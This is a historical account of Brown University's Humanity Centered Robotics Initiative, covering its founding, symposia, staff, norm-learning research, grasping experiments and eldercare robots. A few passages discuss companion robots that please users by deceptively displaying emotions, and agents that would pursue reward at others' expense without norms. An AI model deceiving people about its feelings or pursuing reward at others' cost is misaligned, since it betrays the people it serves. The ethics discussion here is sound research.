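# Brown University's Humanity Centered Robotics Initiative: founding, leadership and structure

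## How faculty symposia became an initiative, 2012 to 2016

The Humanity Centered Robotics Initiative (HCRI) is a group of faculty, students and affiliates at Brown University in Providence, Rhode Island, who study robots, the needs they might meet and the harm they might do. Michael Littman, a computer scientist, and Bertram Malle, a psychologist, have led it for most of its existence. According to HCRI's website, its members come from engineering, computer science, economics, psychiatry and ecology. They share the premise that researchers should find out what people lack before deciding what to build. In a later HCRI announcement, Malle described this as letting "societal needs drive technology development".

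Human-robot interaction (HRI) is the study and design of how people and robots perceive, understand and work with each other. A robot that reminds an elderly person to take a pill raises many more questions of this kind than a welding arm behind a factory fence, because it has to make itself understood, detect whether the person took the pill, and behave in a way that people will put up with at home. Engineers alone are badly placed to answer these questions. Chad Jenkins, the roboticist who founded HCRI with Littman and Malle, told Brown University's news office in 2012 that robots were leaving factories and laboratories for places where they work among people.

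### Two symposia under an earlier name

The group formed while Brown was looking for research areas to invest in. In November 2012, the student newspaper, the Brown Daily Herald (2012), reported that faculty teams had until 3 December to submit two-page preliminary proposals. Administrators and a faculty committee would pick six ideas to develop further, then choose two or three broad initiatives. More than 100 faculty members submitted 82 proposals for these "Signature Academic Initiatives", according to Brown University (2013).

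A week after the deadline, on Monday 10 December 2012, Jenkins, Littman and Malle held the first symposium of what they then called the Initiative in Human-Robot Interaction. *CS Faculty Co-Host Human-Robot Interaction Symposium* (Tarbox, 2012) describes 20 informal ten-minute faculty talks under five themes: Perception, Decision, Interaction, Action and Impact. The computer science department, Brown's Digital Society Initiative and the university's offices for research initiatives and technology ventures helped pay for it. The organisers wanted to build a network of Brown scholars whose work touched on HRI, and to draw attention to what the university could already do in the field. That would have suited a team competing for one of a few places, though Tarbox does not mention the competition.

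Jenkins had been on Brown's faculty since 2004, whereas Littman had returned to the university only that summer. In *Curriculum Vitae*, Jenkins (2020) gives his role in HCRI as "Founder" from 2012 to 2015. It also lists him as a visiting scientist from July 2012 to January 2013 at Willow Garage, the company that made the PR2 research robot, so he helped to start the Brown group while holding a post in California. "Founder" is his own description, but announcements from the time support it by listing him as an organiser of both early symposia, with Littman and Malle.

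The second symposium took place on 6 May 2013, still under the name "HRI Initiative". Brown CS's *CS Faculty organized Second Human-Robot Interaction Symposium* lists 18 presentations, on topics from design and materials to health and medicine. The organisers asked all participants to write a short paragraph on what their work could contribute, and over lunch people sketched on a wall of whiteboards how their projects might form clusters. Malle counted more than 70 attendees from 21 departments and other units, including orthopaedics, archaeology, music and sociology, though attendance indicated interest more than commitment to a research project. The Office of the Provost, Brown's chief academic officer, and the Office of the Vice President for Research (OVPR) had joined the computer science department as sponsors.

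The present name came into use within the next four months. On 3 September 2013, Brown CS's *HCRI Speaker Series Announced* (2013) invited the university to a series of Wednesday talks by the "Humanity Centered Robotics Initiative". Manuela Veloso, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, was to give the first on 18 September. The announcement gives no reason for the change, but the new name shifts the emphasis from an academic field, "human-robot interaction", to a purpose.

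### Which year counts as the founding

Published accounts give different starting dates for HCRI because they count from different events. Jenkins's curriculum vitae dates it to 2012, the year of the first symposium. *Robotics initiative gets University support*, a Brown University press release from January 2016, says a group of faculty started HCRI "about three years ago", which points to the winter of the first symposium or the months just after it. The release also describes the two early symposia as HCRI events, although both took place before the name existed.

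Malle gave a much later date in The Brown Daily Herald's *HCRI advances technology to solve human problems* (2016). He said that he and Littman had secured continued support from the provost, Richard Locke, in the summer of 2015 and had officially launched HCRI that December. "Launched" must mean the start of a staffed and funded organisation, because by then the group had used its name for more than two years and had run a speaker series and an international symposium. Malle, Littman and their colleague Joe Austerweil also had money from DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, for a project on robots with a sense of social norms.

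HCRI formed and took its name before 2014, although some readers will see it dated to "around 2014", when it became visible outside the university. In April 2014 the group co-sponsored Rhode Island's first Robot Block Party, where 45 exhibitors showed robots to more than 1,800 visitors in a Brown sports arena. Brown University (2014) called Jenkins "one of the leaders of HCRI" in its account of the day. That autumn a course was named after the initiative, according to Littman and Gonsher's (2014) page *CS 1951C, Designing Humanity Centered Robots, Spring 2014*, whose timetable runs from September to December despite its title.

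Brown may have first given HCRI formal standing in 2013 or early 2014. In February 2014, Robohub reposted *Automation, not domination* (2014), an article for general readers by Jenkins and Alexandra Peseri, a student who had worked as an HCRI research assistant. According to its contributors' note, Brown had chosen HCRI "among competing proposals as a Signature Academic Initiative". The 82 proposals were still under consideration in February 2013, so Brown made the choice between then and February 2014. The note is weak evidence for a decision of this size, and Brown's 2016 release does not mention the decision. The competition as a whole did lead to some funding. Brown University's *Engineering Projects Get Seed Funding* (2014) attributes that year's record OVPR seed awards to funds set aside for projects that grew out of the competition, and lists robots for the care of ageing people among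 the topics.

Jenkins held his Brown post until August 2015 and moved to the University of Michigan that September, before the official launch. Neither the January 2016 release nor the *Herald* article of the following month mentions him, so readers who rely on the 2016 coverage will find only two of the three founders.

### What the university paid for

The 2016 support had four parts, according to the release. It let HCRI hire an associate director and a postdoctoral researcher, put on conferences and symposia, and give out seed funds, meaning small internal awards for early research, from the following semester. The *Herald* added rooms on the eighth floor of the Sciences Library, which Brown was then renovating. HCRI planned to sort its work loosely into six clusters:

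- Robots for Scientific Research, for fields such as geology and archaeology
- Motion Systems Science, on how robots get around
- Design and Making, on systems that suit a particular task
- Perception and Decision-Making, which covered artificial intelligence and computer vision
- Robots for Independent Living, for healthcare and the care of older people
- Ethics, Policy, and Security, on how to bring robots safely into society

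Several of these descend from the areas of the May 2013 symposium. Ethics and policy had no area of its own there.

Neither Brown nor the *Herald* published the amount of the support or how long it would last. The release could describe funding two salaries for, say, three years or indefinitely, which are very different commitments.

Locke's reasons are better documented. He told the *Herald* that other major universities were investing heavily in the technical side of robotics, while Brown's programme "focuses on human problems". In the release he called the approach "distinctively Brown" and said it would set HCRI apart from programmes elsewhere. His argument was partly about competition, since a university of Brown's size would have struggled to outspend the big engineering schools. By bringing psychologists and economists together with a handful of roboticists, Brown could take a position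 that those schools had not taken.

### From studying job losses to averting them

The HRI Initiative's founders first set out their aims as questions in the May 2013 announcement. They asked which needs of society robots can help to fulfil, and what technology and scientific knowledge that would take. They also asked what human jobs making and maintaining robots would require, what the social, economic and political effects would be on people who live and work with robots, and how students should prepare. By September 2013 the list had become three goals: understand the needs of society, advance human-centred technology, and assess the economic, social, legal, ethical and policy consequences.

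HCRI's website keeps the three parts but goes further in the last one, where members commit to studying the impact of robots on society and building what they learn into design, "with a goal of averting labor replacement and privileged access to technology". A group that means to avert job losses, rather than only assess them and publish whatever it finds, must at some point decline to build a robot that works. The page gives no test for telling a machine that replaces workers from one that helps them.

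The founders may not all have believed that replacement could be averted. In their article, Jenkins and Peseri expected automation to shrink less-skilled, repetitive work without causing mass unemployment, and they quoted an estimate by the technology writer Martin Ford that software could immediately replace over 50 million American jobs. They wanted people to ask which tasks are better left to humans, which to machines, and how to combine the two. Their answer for displaced workers was largely education. This view assumes a good deal of replacement, though it is compatible with wanting to spare particular jobs.

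### The Societal Implications of Robotics Symposium

HCRI presented its aims to outsiders on 1 May 2015 at the first Societal Implications of Robotics Symposium (SIRoS), which Littman and Malle organised with support from the provost's office. The programme, in HCRI's *Societal Implications of Robotics Symposium (SIRoS)*, had three panels between two public keynotes. The panels covered economics, education and care; ethics and law; and, under the title "Threat of Intelligence?", the danger of very capable machines.

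Illah Nourbakhsh, of Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, gave the opening keynote. He argued that robots, combined with the growing number of connected devices, could take power from citizens and make society more unequal. He proposed that communities become fluent enough in the technology to use it for their own ends. Bill Smart of Oregon State University closed the day with a talk on law. He warned against what he calls the "Android Fallacy", thinking of robots as anything more than deterministic machines, because lawmakers might pick up the habit from roboticists and write it into legislation.

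Littman told Brown University's news office that he found the idea in the first keynote "very unsettling". In economic terms, he said, each worker has less power as the things people own get better at doing the work people now do. Speakers returned to the problem in all three panels. Littman said nobody argued outright for stopping robotics research, but someone suggested slowing it down a little so that society could put policies in place for sharing the gains. He thought the problem was fundamentally about a society's values rather than robotics itself.

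If Littman was right about that, the goal of averting labour replacement will be hard for HCRI to achieve. Tax and ownership decide who gains from a machine at least as much as its design does, and a university robotics group controls neither. Two years later, in Brown CS's *An Inflection Point*, he recalled that Nourbakhsh's keynote had included an early mention of a guaranteed basic income, which is also a remedy for governments to adopt. He said the question of how to keep the value of humans from declining "really struck" him at the 2015 symposium. In that year's programme, HCRI still promised only to study the ramifications of new robots. The stronger wording about averting replacement appears on a web page that lists the associate director, a post the 2016 support created. The symposium probably strengthened the aim, although no published statement connects the two.

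Malle, one of the organisers, reported that most, if not all, participants at the May 2015 meeting "considered it extremely unlikely" that machines would ever become a threat by surpassing human intelligence, though he thought the mere possibility deserved careful study. This was his impression of a group of invited guests, and it does not show how researchers judge the question now. He saw more pressing problems in equal access to technology, privacy, the right to earn a living, and the weakening of social relations.

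He also described a dilemma about honesty in designing companion robots. People readily read feelings into machines that have none. A robot that shows no emotion is honest but disappoints its user, while one that displays emotion pleases the user through deception. He suggested that one solution would be to give robots internal states that work much like caring, which they could express without deceiving anyone. To protect against machines with dangerous values, he proposed developing and selecting robots within communities and teaching them each community's norms. He thought this would be easier for robots with narrower jobs, such as looking after one elderly person in one apartment.

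The second symposium, on 30 March 2017, was a one-day lead-in to We Robot, a conference on robot law and policy. In its description of the event, HCRI named the same two fears as on the website, that new technology would serve only those who can afford or operate it and that it would replace whole segments of the workforce, and added deceptive attachments to robot partners. Littman and Malle changed the format to short position statements so that the audience could challenge them, and people threw a padded cube containing a microphone from speaker to speaker.

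More than 20 experts spoke, according to *Robots, Artificial Intelligence take the stage at Brown + video* (Miller, 2017). The work of Milind Tambe, of the University of Southern California, was the clearest example of putting a social need first. His group had used artificial intelligence, without robots, to spread awareness of HIV among homeless people in Los Angeles, and the share who took a test rose significantly. Julie Shah, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said she rarely heard people in healthcare and the other fields where she worked express fears about machines taking over, because they presumed that humans would stay in the loop. Asked whether machines would one day do everything, she answered "Possibly", but added that she did not yet think it a practical concern. HCRI planned a third symposium for 2019.

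## Leaders, faculty and laboratories

After Jenkins left in 2015, Littman and Malle ran HCRI as co-directors. Littman works on reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most numerical reward over time. According to his biography on HCRI's website, he earned his doctorate at Brown in 1996, taught at Duke, worked at AT&T from 2000 to 2002 and then spent ten years at Rutgers, where he chaired the computer science department from 2009. He then returned to Brown as a full professor.

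Malle studied people before he began working on robots. He studied philosophy, linguistics and psychology at Graz in Austria, earned his doctorate at Stanford in 1995 and taught at the University of Oregon before joining Brown in 2008. His research examines how people decide whether someone acted on purpose, how they explain the act, and when they blame the person for it. The Davis Institute for AI's *Bertram F. Malle* also lists him as a past president of the Society of Philosophy and Psychology.

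The US Office of Naval Research had just funded Tufts, Brown and Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute to study "moral competence" in robots when Malle gave an interview to Brown University (2014). He divided moral competence into four abilities: knowing the norms of one's community, acting by them, noticing and judging when others break them, and having the words to justify or apologise for a breach. His laboratory would first study these abilities in humans, then work with computer scientists to build them into a robot, and finally test whether people trusted the robot enough to leave a relative in its care. He did not expect to find a single "moral module" in the brain, and he thought it would be a mistake to try to build one for a robot.

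### The norms project

The DARPA-funded project on social norms combined the two directors' fields. They worked with Joe Austerweil, who was in Malle's department, Cognitive, Linguistic and Psychological Sciences (CLPS), and with researchers at Tufts. In HCRI's *Featured Research*, the group uses "norm competence" to mean the ability to represent, learn and follow a community's norms, and argues that artificial systems need it to be safe and useful among people.

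The project's premise is that norms constrain how an agent pursues its goals rather than adding new ones. For example, a robot fetching a library book would get there soonest by racing between the shelves, but the norm against running rules that out. HCRI argues that without such limits, an agent would choose whatever rewarded it most, at other people's expense. The three parts of the programme covered how people represent and recall norms, how people learn them, and how an agent turns them into action.

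Malle, Scheutz and Austerweil (2015), in *Networks of Social and Moral Norms in Human and Robot Agents*, proposed that human norms are learned flexibly, have an internal structure, become active depending on context, and change continuously. Sarathy, Scheutz and colleagues (2017), in *Mental Representations and Computational Modeling of Context-Specific Human Norm Systems*, tested the claim about context. They recruited 100 people online and showed each of them four pictures of everyday scenes, such as a library, a cave or a jogging path. With a minute per picture, one group typed what people are allowed to do there, another what they are not allowed to do, and a third what they are supposed to do. Among those asked what is allowed in the library, 84% wrote "reading" and 68% "studying". Of the 56 permissions analyzed, the seven most common for each of eight scenes, only five appeared in more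 than one scene.

In the second experiment, 360 people saw the same pictures and judged 14 actions for each. Seven were the first group's most frequent answers for that scene, and seven came from other scenes. Participants who were asked whether the actions were permitted accepted 97.2% of those from the same scene but only 66.1% of those from other scenes. For the library, the figures were 99% and 43%. The researchers had excluded actions from other scenes that were physically implausible in the one shown, so a "no" usually meant that the action was improper there rather than impossible.

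The team then wrote an algorithm to learn these judgements. It stores each norm as a rule with two numbers between 0 and 1:

[α, β] :: context ⇒ permitted(action)

The lower number, α, is the degree to which the evidence supports the norm, and β is the degree to which the evidence leaves it possible. A wide gap means that the evidence is thin. "In a library, one may read" might carry [0.8, 0.95]. The algorithm starts from complete ignorance and processes one participant's answers at a time. At each step it updates both numbers with a weighted sum:

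new value = p₁ × old value + p₂ × value implied by the new answers

The weights p₁ and p₂ set how much old knowledge counts relative to new evidence. After 30 participants, the intervals had narrowed and moved close to the share of people who had said yes, which the algorithm was not given. Running, sitting, walking and washing hands appeared in both test scenes, the library and the jogging path, and the algorithm learned separate values for each place.

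This was a small test, with six actions in each of two scenes. The researchers also specified the scene for the algorithm, whereas a robot would have to identify it from its cameras. They counted every participant as equally reliable, although the format allows a librarian's behaviour to weigh more than a running child's.

A fuller analysis, *Cognitive Properties of Norm Representations* (Malle, Austerweil and colleagues, 2021), compared the ten most common norms in each scene and found that 87.5% of prescriptions (things one is supposed to do) belonged to a single scene, against 48.8% of prohibitions. People also recognised a scene's own prescriptions faster than those imported from other scenes (1,087 against 1,330 milliseconds), but there was no such difference for prohibitions. Malle and his co-authors suggest that a place brings to mind what to do there, while a prohibition comes to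 mind only when someone considers the forbidden act. A robot designed on this model would load a short list of proper actions on entering a room and check for prohibitions as it planned each move. The study covered only eight scenes, though, and participants accepted about half of the imported prescriptions, so norms may be less tied to places than the typed answers suggested.

Littman and Austerweil approached norms through reinforcement learning. With Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2016), in *Feature-based Joint Planning and Norm Learning in Collaborative Games*, they wrote an agent's total reward as the sum of two terms:

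R(s) = R_individual(s) + R_norm(s)

Here, s is a state of the world, such as everyone's position in a corridor, and the second term is a bias that all group members share and expect one another to follow. Twenty-five pairs of people played a game in which the two players had to swap ends of a narrow grid without colliding. Players who only responded to their partner's last move should have kept changing rows, whereas players who had settled on a shared norm should have stayed in theirs. The human players changed rows in only 14% of rounds, close to the norm model's prediction, although they collided more often than that model did.

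The equation fits the project's premise imperfectly. If a norm is a term in a sum, a large enough private reward can outweigh it. The game could not show this because both players wanted the same outcome. For a care robot, it would matter a good deal whether a reward could outweigh the norm against deceiving a patient.

*Teaching Robots “Manners”* (DARPA, 2017) announced that the project was complete and that the team had created a model of human norms that programmers could code into machines. DARPA's programme manager, Reza Ghanadan, was more reserved, saying that nobody yet knew how to build meaningful norm processing into working computer systems. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019) stated that no solid cognitive or computational model of human norms existed. The project made real progress on how people represent norms and began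 work on learning them, but the published experiments did not reach the third part, in which a robot acts on what it has learned.

### Stefanie Tellex and the Million Object Challenge

Stefanie Tellex, an assistant professor of computer science, was a leading member of HCRI but not one of its directors. She also ran the Humans to Robots Lab. In Providence Business News' *Five Questions With*, she said she had wanted since childhood to make computers that could talk, and moved to robotics when she realised that a computer needs to know something about the physical world before it can really talk to people. The Brown Daily Herald's *Prof works to develop interactive robotic assistant* (2016) quotes her lab's website, which describes robots that ask questions when confused and request help when stuck.

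Tellex's 2015 DARPA Young Faculty Award funded work on this kind of exchange. Conventional systems wait for a complete command before acting. Tellex proposed that the robot interpret speech and gesture as they arrive and respond immediately with its own words and gestures, so that the person can correct misunderstandings early. She aimed to make interaction up to twice as fast and up to eight times as accurate as methods without feedback (Polhemus, 2015, *Stefanie Tellex Wins A DARPA Young Faculty Award*). By 2017, when DARPA extended the work with a Director's Fellowship, robots could carry out simple fetching tasks faster and more accurately, according to The Brown Daily Herald's *Four professors awarded DARPA Director's Fellowship* (2017).

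The Million Object Challenge dealt with how a robot picks up the object it has to fetch. Tellex wanted laboratories around the world to have their robots practise on everyday objects and share what they learned, until the collection covered a million items. The project used Baxter, a two-armed industrial robot from Rethink Robotics.

Oberlin and Tellex (2015) explain the method in *Autonomously Acquiring Instance-Based Object Models from Experience*. Baxter photographs an object from many angles, measures its depth with an infrared sensor in the arm, and scores the possible places to grip it. The grip that scores best often fails, so the robot has to experiment. A ruler held near one end, for example, twists out of the gripper. An object can have more than 1,000 possible grips and each attempt takes over 15 seconds, so trying every grip once would take more than four hours. Oberlin and Tellex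 treated the choice as a "bandit problem", named after a row of slot machines with unknown odds. Their algorithm starts with the grips that scored best, counts successes and failures, and stops once the counts make it likely enough that a grip is good. After each successful lift, Baxter shakes the object hard to check its hold.

Practice raised the success rate on 30 household objects from 55% to 75%. People still had to set some of the arm's heights and stand objects back up when the robot knocked them over. A robot that learns one particular mug this way also cannot pick up mugs in general. Oberlin and Tellex accepted this limit in exchange for reliability, but it makes a shared library far less useful to a household whose mugs aren't in it.

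The challenge brought the lab a lot of attention. Tellex's video about it won Rethink's first video competition, and the prize was the lab's third Baxter. Robohub's *Brown University wins inaugural Rethink Robotics Video Challenge* (2015) reported more than 90 entries from 19 countries. The number of objects stayed small. MIT Technology Review's *Robots That Teach Each Other* (2016) reported roughly 200, about one five-thousandth of the goal. They included a rubber duck, a garlic press and a sippy cup that had belonged to Tellex's son.

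Tellex told Brown University (2015) that the 300 Baxters in research laboratories could reach a million objects in about 11 days if they worked through their idle hours. That would have required each robot to finish an object about every five minutes, day and night. The Humans to Robots Lab wrote on its blog that scanning a single toy circuit part took about 15 minutes, not counting any practice at gripping. At that speed, the whole fleet would have needed nearly five weeks, or about half that if each robot scanned with both arms at once, and someone would have had to keep handing the robots new objects.

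Other laboratories would also have needed the software. Tellex's group installed it on a Baxter belonging to Daniela Rus's group and was surprised by how much the two robots differed. The sign-up page, the Humans to Robots Lab's *Million Object Challenge*, describes the project as in "early alpha testing" and the scanning software as not yet released. John Oberlin, the graduate student who had built much of the system, wrote his dissertation on a related problem in robot vision, *Light Fields and Synthetic Aperture Photography for Robotic Perception* (Oberlin, 2019). The challenge produced a working method and a small shared dataset, but the worldwide collection remained a proposal.

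### Staff and postdoctoral researchers

Peter Haas, the associate director, came from business and development work. He had co-founded XactSense, which made drones for laser mapping, and before that AIDG, which helped small hardware companies in emerging markets. He had a philosophy degree from Yale. He also co-authored *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots* (2020) with Malle, Rosen and colleagues.

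Ian Gonsher, the design instructor, had trained in industrial design, art history and furniture making, and held a faculty post in Brown's School of Engineering. His research for HCRI was on telepresence robots, which let a distant person appear on a screen that moves around a room. Most show only the person's head. Gonsher tried a screen almost as large as a person, so that gestures would be visible, and another version shaped like a small table.

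Suzanne Alden managed HCRI's grants and administration alongside her job as finance and grants manager for the computer science department. She had spent ten years raising money for Rhode Island charities. Haas must have done much of the daily work, since Alden's time was divided and both directors taught and ran laboratories.

A later HCRI staff page lists two postdoctoral researchers who studied people's reactions to robots. Elizabeth Phillips received her doctorate in human factors psychology from the University of Central Florida in 2016 and had worked with a research consortium on future human-robot teams. At Brown she applied psychology to the design of robots as partners, assistants and companions. Maartje de Graaf, a social scientist from the University of Twente, came with a Rubicon grant from the Dutch national research council to study how people explain the behaviour of humans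 and robots. This matters to designers because people who explain a robot's action by what it "wanted" will expect the robot to explain itself in the same terms. Both researchers also joined ARIES, HCRI's project with Hasbro on robotic pets for older people.

### Who the 28 researchers were

HCRI's website lists 28 researchers alphabetically, with their departments. The list is undated but probably comes from 2016 or soon after, since it appears beside Haas's biography and leaves out several people who were prominent later.

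| Department | Number | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Computer Science | 7 | Amy Greenwald, Jun Ki Lee, Michael Littman, James MacGlashan, Erik Sudderth, Stefanie Tellex, Eli Upfal |
| CLPS | 7 | Dima Amso, David Badre, Thomas Serre, Steven Sloman, Joo-Hyun Song, Daniel Ullman, Xuan Zhao |
| Engineering | 6 | Iris Bahar, Kenny Breuer, Chris Bull, Ian Gonsher, Sherief Reda, Gabriel Taubin |
| Ecology and Evolutionary Biology | 3 | Stephen Gatesy, Jim Kellner, Tom Roberts |
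| Applied Mathematics | 2 | Stuart Geman, Matthew Harrison |
| Economics | 1 | Andrew Foster |
| Psychiatry | 1 | Michael Armey |
| Earth, Environmental and Planetary Sciences | 1 | Jack Mustard |

Half of them came from the co-directors' departments. Malle is listed only as co-director, so the psychologists' share is slightly larger than the table shows. Austerweil is missing, perhaps because he had moved to the University of Wisconsin, which the 2017 norms paper gives as his affiliation.

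This range of fields is still unusual for a robotics group, and it suits some of the six clusters that HCRI announced in 2016 better than others. Ecologists and a planetary scientist are natural partners for Robots for Scientific Research, and a psychiatrist for Robots for Independent Living. Computer scientists and psychologists could staff Perception and Decision-Making, and the engineers clearly fit into Motion Systems Science and into Design and Making.

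Ethics, Policy, and Security was the weak area. The list has nobody from philosophy, sociology, political science or law, though when Brown University announced its support, Littman named sociology among the fields the work would need. Brown has no law school, which explains only the lack of legal scholars. Malle's training covered some of the philosophy. The group aimed to prevent the replacement of workers but had only one economist.

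### Laboratories and shared rooms

HCRI did not own most of the laboratories where its members worked. Tellex, Littman, Malle and George Konidaris, a computer scientist who joined Brown from Duke, each led a research group with its own students and grants. The featured research includes a project of Konidaris's on motion planning, the problem of moving a robot from one pose to another without hitting anything. Ordinary software took seconds to find a path. Konidaris and a team at Duke built a custom circuit that examined many possible movements at once and found a path in under a millisecond. According to the Wits Fund's *George Konidaris*, he co-invented the technology while at Duke and co-founded a company, Realtime Robotics, based on it. HCRI could fairly present the project as a member's work, although it did not initiate it.

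HCRI itself added two rooms on the eighth floor of the Sciences Library. The Human-Robot Interaction Lab was a mock living room where researchers could watch how people behave with a robot. HCRI planned to equip it with motion sensors, cameras and humanoid robots. The other room was a workshop for robotics and the "Internet of Things", meaning everyday objects with networked computers inside. It had soldering stations, a 3D printer, a circuit-board cutter and a stock of parts that HCRI paid for, so students could build cheap prototypes without first ordering components.

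HCRI's *Research Spaces* lists these rooms with two that already existed: the robotics laboratory in Brown's computing building, for software and testing, and the Brown Design Workshop, which Gonsher had co-founded, for building robots. HCRI was putting them all on one wireless network so that a team could build a robot in one place and test it in another without reconfiguring it. It was also looking for a place on campus to fly drones.

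Affiliated professors had access to rooms, robots, a network and colleagues, and a chance of a seed grant. HCRI's pages mention no duties in return, and members kept their own departments, students and funders. This made it easy to join, which helps explain how an initiative with a handful of staff could list 28 researchers. It also gave the directors little power to steer members' research towards the social needs they had in mind.

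Collaboration depended more on individuals who worked across the groups. James MacGlashan, a postdoctoral researcher, wrote a reinforcement learning toolkit called BURLAP and co-authored the paper on the corridor experiment with Littman and Austerweil. He also worked with an undergraduate, Krishna Aluru, to make the toolkit run inside the video game Minecraft. The Computing Community Consortium (2015) described this project as one of three efforts in Tellex's lab.

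## How seed money, courses and partners were meant to produce projects

HCRI's directors could not assign research to members, so they planned to attract them with resources. According to its research page, HCRI would offer access to rooms, robots and a network, and would prompt new work with seed grants, awards and hackathons (short events at which teams build something quickly). Teams from several departments would then use their early results to apply for outside grants and to interest companies. In the longer term, HCRI hoped to commercialise and license robotics research done at Brown.

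The seed grant matters most at the start of a collaboration, because outside funders rarely pay for an idea with no results behind it. A psychologist and an engineer who have never worked together can use a small sum for parts and a student's time to build a first prototype or run a pilot study.

### HCRI's seed grants and the university's

Brown University announced HCRI's own seed grants for the spring of 2016. According to The Brown Daily Herald, they were meant to bring more people into robotics research and encourage them to collaborate. HCRI does not appear to have published any further details, including the amounts, recipients or selection rules, and no account of the projects described below mentions an HCRI seed grant. HCRI may have made small awards without announcing them, or it may never have made any.

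The seed programme run by OVPR, the university's research office, is separate and much better documented. It has supported faculty in all fields since 2003. According to The Brown Daily Herald's *Faculty spanning many departments receive Seed awards*, OVPR calls for applications at the start of the academic year, Brown faculty review them, and the vice president for research makes the final decision. OVPR expects winners to submit a competitive proposal for a sizable project to an outside funder within a year of the seed period's end, according to Brown University's *Research Seed Awards*. In 2024 the programme gave close to $1.2 million to 22 projects, an average of a little over $50,000 each.

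Amy Carroll, OVPR's director of research development, told the *Herald* that about $5.1 million of internal funding between 2006 and 2016 had helped researchers win $70 million in outside grants, which she called a 13:1 return. OVPR at least tracked what followed from its awards, but the ratio probably overstates the awards' effect, because reviewers choose strong applicants and some of them would have won outside money anyway.

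HCRI's members also won seed awards from the OVPR programme. Littman had won one by 2017, and Gabriel Taubin, an engineer on HCRI's list of researchers, received one in 2010. Any seed award to an HCRI member could therefore have come from either source, and the awards that Brown has announced came from OVPR.

### From a class project to a powered walker

The research behind Tablebot, the best-documented project, began with a student project in the course Designing Humanity Centered Robots in the autumn of 2014. Tablebot was a mobile prototype robot, built into the furniture of a room, that combined artificial intelligence with telepresence. The course also produced other robots, including a large-screen telepresence robot that HCRI publicised before a later class exhibition.

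Gonsher and Tellex wanted to develop Tablebot into something that would help older people stay in their own homes. They expected the number of retired people to grow by a third over the next decade while the workforce caring for them shrank. Polhemus (2017) reported in *Ian Gonsher, Jeff Huang, And Stefanie Tellex Win OVPR Seed Awards* that OVPR gave them a seed award that February for "Walkerbot", a cross between a telepresence robot and a powered walker. It would steady its users, collect biometric data as they walked, and let a doctor examine them or respond to an emergency remotely. Gonsher and Tellex also hoped it would make users less lonely.

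Three years later, three Brown undergraduates won first place and $40,000 in a contest sponsored by MassRobotics, with a walker that adjusts to its user's pace. They beat teams that included graduate students. The rules called for a robot that combined at least two kinds of sensor data to understand its surroundings better. Polhemus (2020), in *Brown And RISD Undergrads Win A $40K Challenge By Analog Devices, MassRobotics*, explains that the team's sensors estimated the user's centre of mass and what the user was trying to do, such as sit down or walk downhill. The walker then braked or sped up to stay in the right position. It needed both estimates because braking at the wrong moment could cause a fall.

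HCRI links the winning project to the earlier one on its home page, where it says that a student team took Walkerbot to a $40,000 win and that OVPR had "initially sponsored" it. Polhemus's 2020 article does not mention HCRI, Gonsher or the name Walkerbot, and it describes fall prevention but no telepresence. The link is still believable, because Tellex held the 2017 award and advised the winning team with George Konidaris.

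By HCRI's own account, the seed money came from OVPR. HCRI supplied the course and perhaps the workshop, where HCRI says students have built award-winning robots. The course ran more than a year before the university's 2016 support, so that support cannot have paid for the first step. Jung Yeop Kim, one of the three students, said they would not have got so far without continuous advice from Brown's School of Public Health. By 2020 the wider team also had members from the medical school, computer science, engineering and the industrial design department of the Rhode Island School of Design (RISD). HCRI had wanted this sort of collaboration. Neither Polhemus nor HCRI reports the large outside grant that an OVPR award is supposed to lead to.

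### ARIES and the robotic cat

ARIES (Affordable Robotic Intelligence for Elderly Support) was HCRI's largest attempt to turn a partnership with a company into a useful robot. In late 2015 the toy company Hasbro had begun selling Joy for All, a robotic cat for older adults that purred, meowed and responded to touch. The partners wanted to make the cat intelligent enough to help older adults, especially those with mild dementia, with small daily tasks such as finding lost glasses or remembering medicine.

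The National Science Foundation (NSF) agreed to fund the work for three years. According to NSF records, the award was $999,803 and ran from 15 August 2017 to 31 August 2023, twice as long as planned. The pandemic is a likely reason, since much of the work required meeting older people, but the records don't give one. HCRI's seed grants cannot have started the collaboration, because Brown was already describing it as "budding" in January 2016, before HCRI had offered any.

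Brown University's *Brown / Hasbro team to design smart robotic companions to assist seniors* lists who was to work on the project. Malle was principal investigator and Littman co-principal investigator. The team also included Haas, the associate director, and HCRI's two postdoctoral researchers. Michael Armey and Gary Epstein-Lubow came from Butler Hospital and Ron Seifer from Bradley Hospital, while Claudia Rebola, an industrial designer at the University of Cincinnati, worked on the design. Hasbro contributed designers, engineers and marketing staff. McKnight's Senior Living, a trade publication, traces the research to a grant proposal that Rebola wrote in 2017 while at RISD, so HCRI shares the credit for winning the funding with her.

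The grant had three stages, which followed HCRI's principle of putting needs first. The researchers would identify daily difficulties that a small, cheap robot could ease, build an animal-like robot to do so, and test its safety, usefulness and acceptability with healthy adults and with older people who had cognitive impairments. Malle said that the literature already supported help with lost objects and medication, and that the first year should uncover problems the team did not know about.

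Price was a constraint from the beginning. Littman pointed out that Hasbro's pets cost about $100 while similar robots cost $5,000 to $6,000, and he wanted ARIES to be available to anyone who needed it. By December 2017 the target was a few hundred dollars, according to *Scientists hope to inject robo-cat with AI to help seniors* (Smith, 2017). The researchers were then starting surveys, focus groups and interviews. They doubted they wanted a talking cat, which Littman said might upset people, and were considering whether it could communicate by moving its head. A cat could probably look towards a lost pair of glasses, but it is much harder to see how it could tell someone which of three pills to take.

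Rebola's graduate class in Cincinnati carried out the best-documented design work. *Co-designing Technologies for Well Being* (Rebola and Ramirez-Loaiza, 2021) lists the needs the project identified: measuring vital signs, preventing falls and responding to emergencies, supporting memory and cognitive health, and keeping people socially connected. The students lived with the existing pets and took one apart, hoping to reuse its components. They found that the manufacturer had pared everything down to save weight and battery life, so they would have to build from scratch.

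Four groups then designed a realistic cat, an abstract cat, a realistic dog and an abstract dog, and showed their ideas to older adults in a focus group. The older adults preferred the realistic animals, but wanted better fur, more lifelike eyes, a soft body and a resemblance to a pet they had once owned. The result was "Scruffy", a model inspired by the Yorkshire terrier, with interchangeable noses and tails. Rebola and Ramirez-Loaiza concluded that the pet's design was more important than its added capabilities, since people access those capabilities only through the pet. They had one semester, recruited whoever was convenient, and left testing whether people would adopt the robot for later.

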